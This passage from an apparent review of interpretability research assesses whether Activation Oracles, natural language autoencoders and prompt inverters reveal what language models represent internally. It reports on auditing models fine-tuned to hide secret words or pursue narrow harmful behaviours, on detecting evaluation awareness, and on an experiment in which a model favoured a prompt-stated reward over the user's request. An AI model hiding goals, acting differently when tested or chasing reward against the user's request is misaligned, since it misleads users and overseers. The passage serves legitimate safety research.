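The original data wasn't public, so Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with their own set of 100 invented people. The prompt contained only a person's name, and the attributes were shuffled. Accuracy on the open models rose from about 5% for an untrained copy to about 14% for the full Activation Oracle. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%.

These results address part of the objection, because prompt recovery can't supply facts that the prompt doesn't contain. The oracles still missed most of the facts, although the fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open questions correctly when asked directly.

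The secret-word tests are a stronger reply. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a particularly clean version, in which three copies of the same model, each tuned to hide a different word, receive identical text. An ideal inverter would reconstruct the same prompt from all three, so a verbaliser that names the right word for each must be reading something that tuning changed.

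Doubts remain about how these methods are evaluated. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), which Karvonen co-wrote, acknowledges that an oracle can score as well as a better one by reconstructing nearby text and answering from that text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise note that a language model given the full input would probably do well on the five tasks they used to score NLAs.

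Some other experiments test whether a description corresponds to something the model uses. In one, the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers edited the NLA's description so that even numbers brought a penalty, converted the original and edited descriptions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's state at one token. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random vector. The reward rule was in the prompt, so the description contained no privileged fact, but the experiment did link the description to the model's behavior.

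The wording of a description also depends on how its verbaliser was trained. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses an experiment that began an NLA's training with implausible explanations instead of the usual summaries. A language model judged 0.7% of the resulting NLA's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the original NLA. A description may therefore read like a sensible account of a model's reasoning partly because of the examples its verbaliser was first trained on.

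Researchers have also found that models explain their own states better than other models can. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes this to architecture, because a model already works in its own representational space, while another model needs extra training to read it. AVPO's results fit this explanation, since a 4B Qwen decoder eventually read Llama's states better than Llama did.

### Recovering a prompt and learning a model's goals

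AVPO is trained to reconstruct the input text, so its score on harmful requests measures how well it recovers what the user wanted and provides no evidence about what the model would do. Suppose a user asks two models to help with a bank transfer, one that would help honestly and one that its developer has trained to divert the money. A perfect inverter would reconstruct the same request from both.

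Inversion can still help researchers study how a model represents its input. *InverseScope* (Luo, Zhou and Dong, 2025) generates many texts whose hidden states lie near an observed one. What these texts have in common suggests which features of the input the state represents most strongly. But identifying those features is still far from identifying a goal.

A more direct test is to give an original model and its fine-tuned version the same prompt and compare their states. Karvonen and colleagues ran this test on six models tuned to give bad medical advice, give risky financial advice or promote dangerous sports. They gave the oracle the difference between the two states, and an auditing agent used its answer to guess what the tuning had changed. The average score was 2 out of 5. A score of 2 means the agent identified the subject of the training, and higher scores required detecting that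 something was wrong with the model. Most of these models behaved normally outside their narrow subject, so there may have been little more to find.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Activation Difference Lens, an older method that doesn't require training a verbaliser, still did better on average than both Activation Oracles and NLAs in this kind of audit.

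Claims about evaluation awareness face a similar difficulty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs mentioned evaluation less often after test prompts were made more realistic. This could mean that the model represented the prompts differently, but a verbaliser that reconstructed the prompts could also detect which ones looked artificial. When the researchers altered the model's internal representation of being tested, the NLA measure changed as expected, which prompt recovery is less likely to explain. Even so, a representation of being tested doesn't show what the model intends to do about it.

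### From open models to frontier models

The argument about training objectives doesn't depend on model size. Developers who reward only a larger model's replies also give it no direct reward for hiding the input. Heeding the warning about shared hidden states is therefore a sensible precaution for frontier models too.

The recovery rates are much harder to extend to frontier models. AVPO's main tests used 8B and 24B target models and texts of up to 64 tokens, and its harmful-request and clinical tests used only the 8B model. Frontier models often process far longer inputs, and Rep2Text's scores fell as passages got longer. A grade of 0.77 on 16-token requests is weak evidence of how well a long conversation could be recovered from one state.

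Verbalisers can be useful on larger models, but the results show no simple trend with size. The NLA for Opus 4.6 reconstructed hidden states less accurately than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models, but its descriptions did best on four of five tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that the three systems had different training budgets. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, secret words were easier to detect in Qwen2.5-7B than in Gemma-3-12B, and easier in Gemma-3-27B than in Llama-3.3-70B.

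Most of the auditing tests also use models with one narrow behavior added by fine-tuning. Karvonen and colleagues point out that realistic training changes a model in many more ways. Access to the weights matters too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the weights of the Claude models they studied, but a partner that receives only hidden states would need another way to train an inverter, such as submitting its own texts and recording the resulting states.
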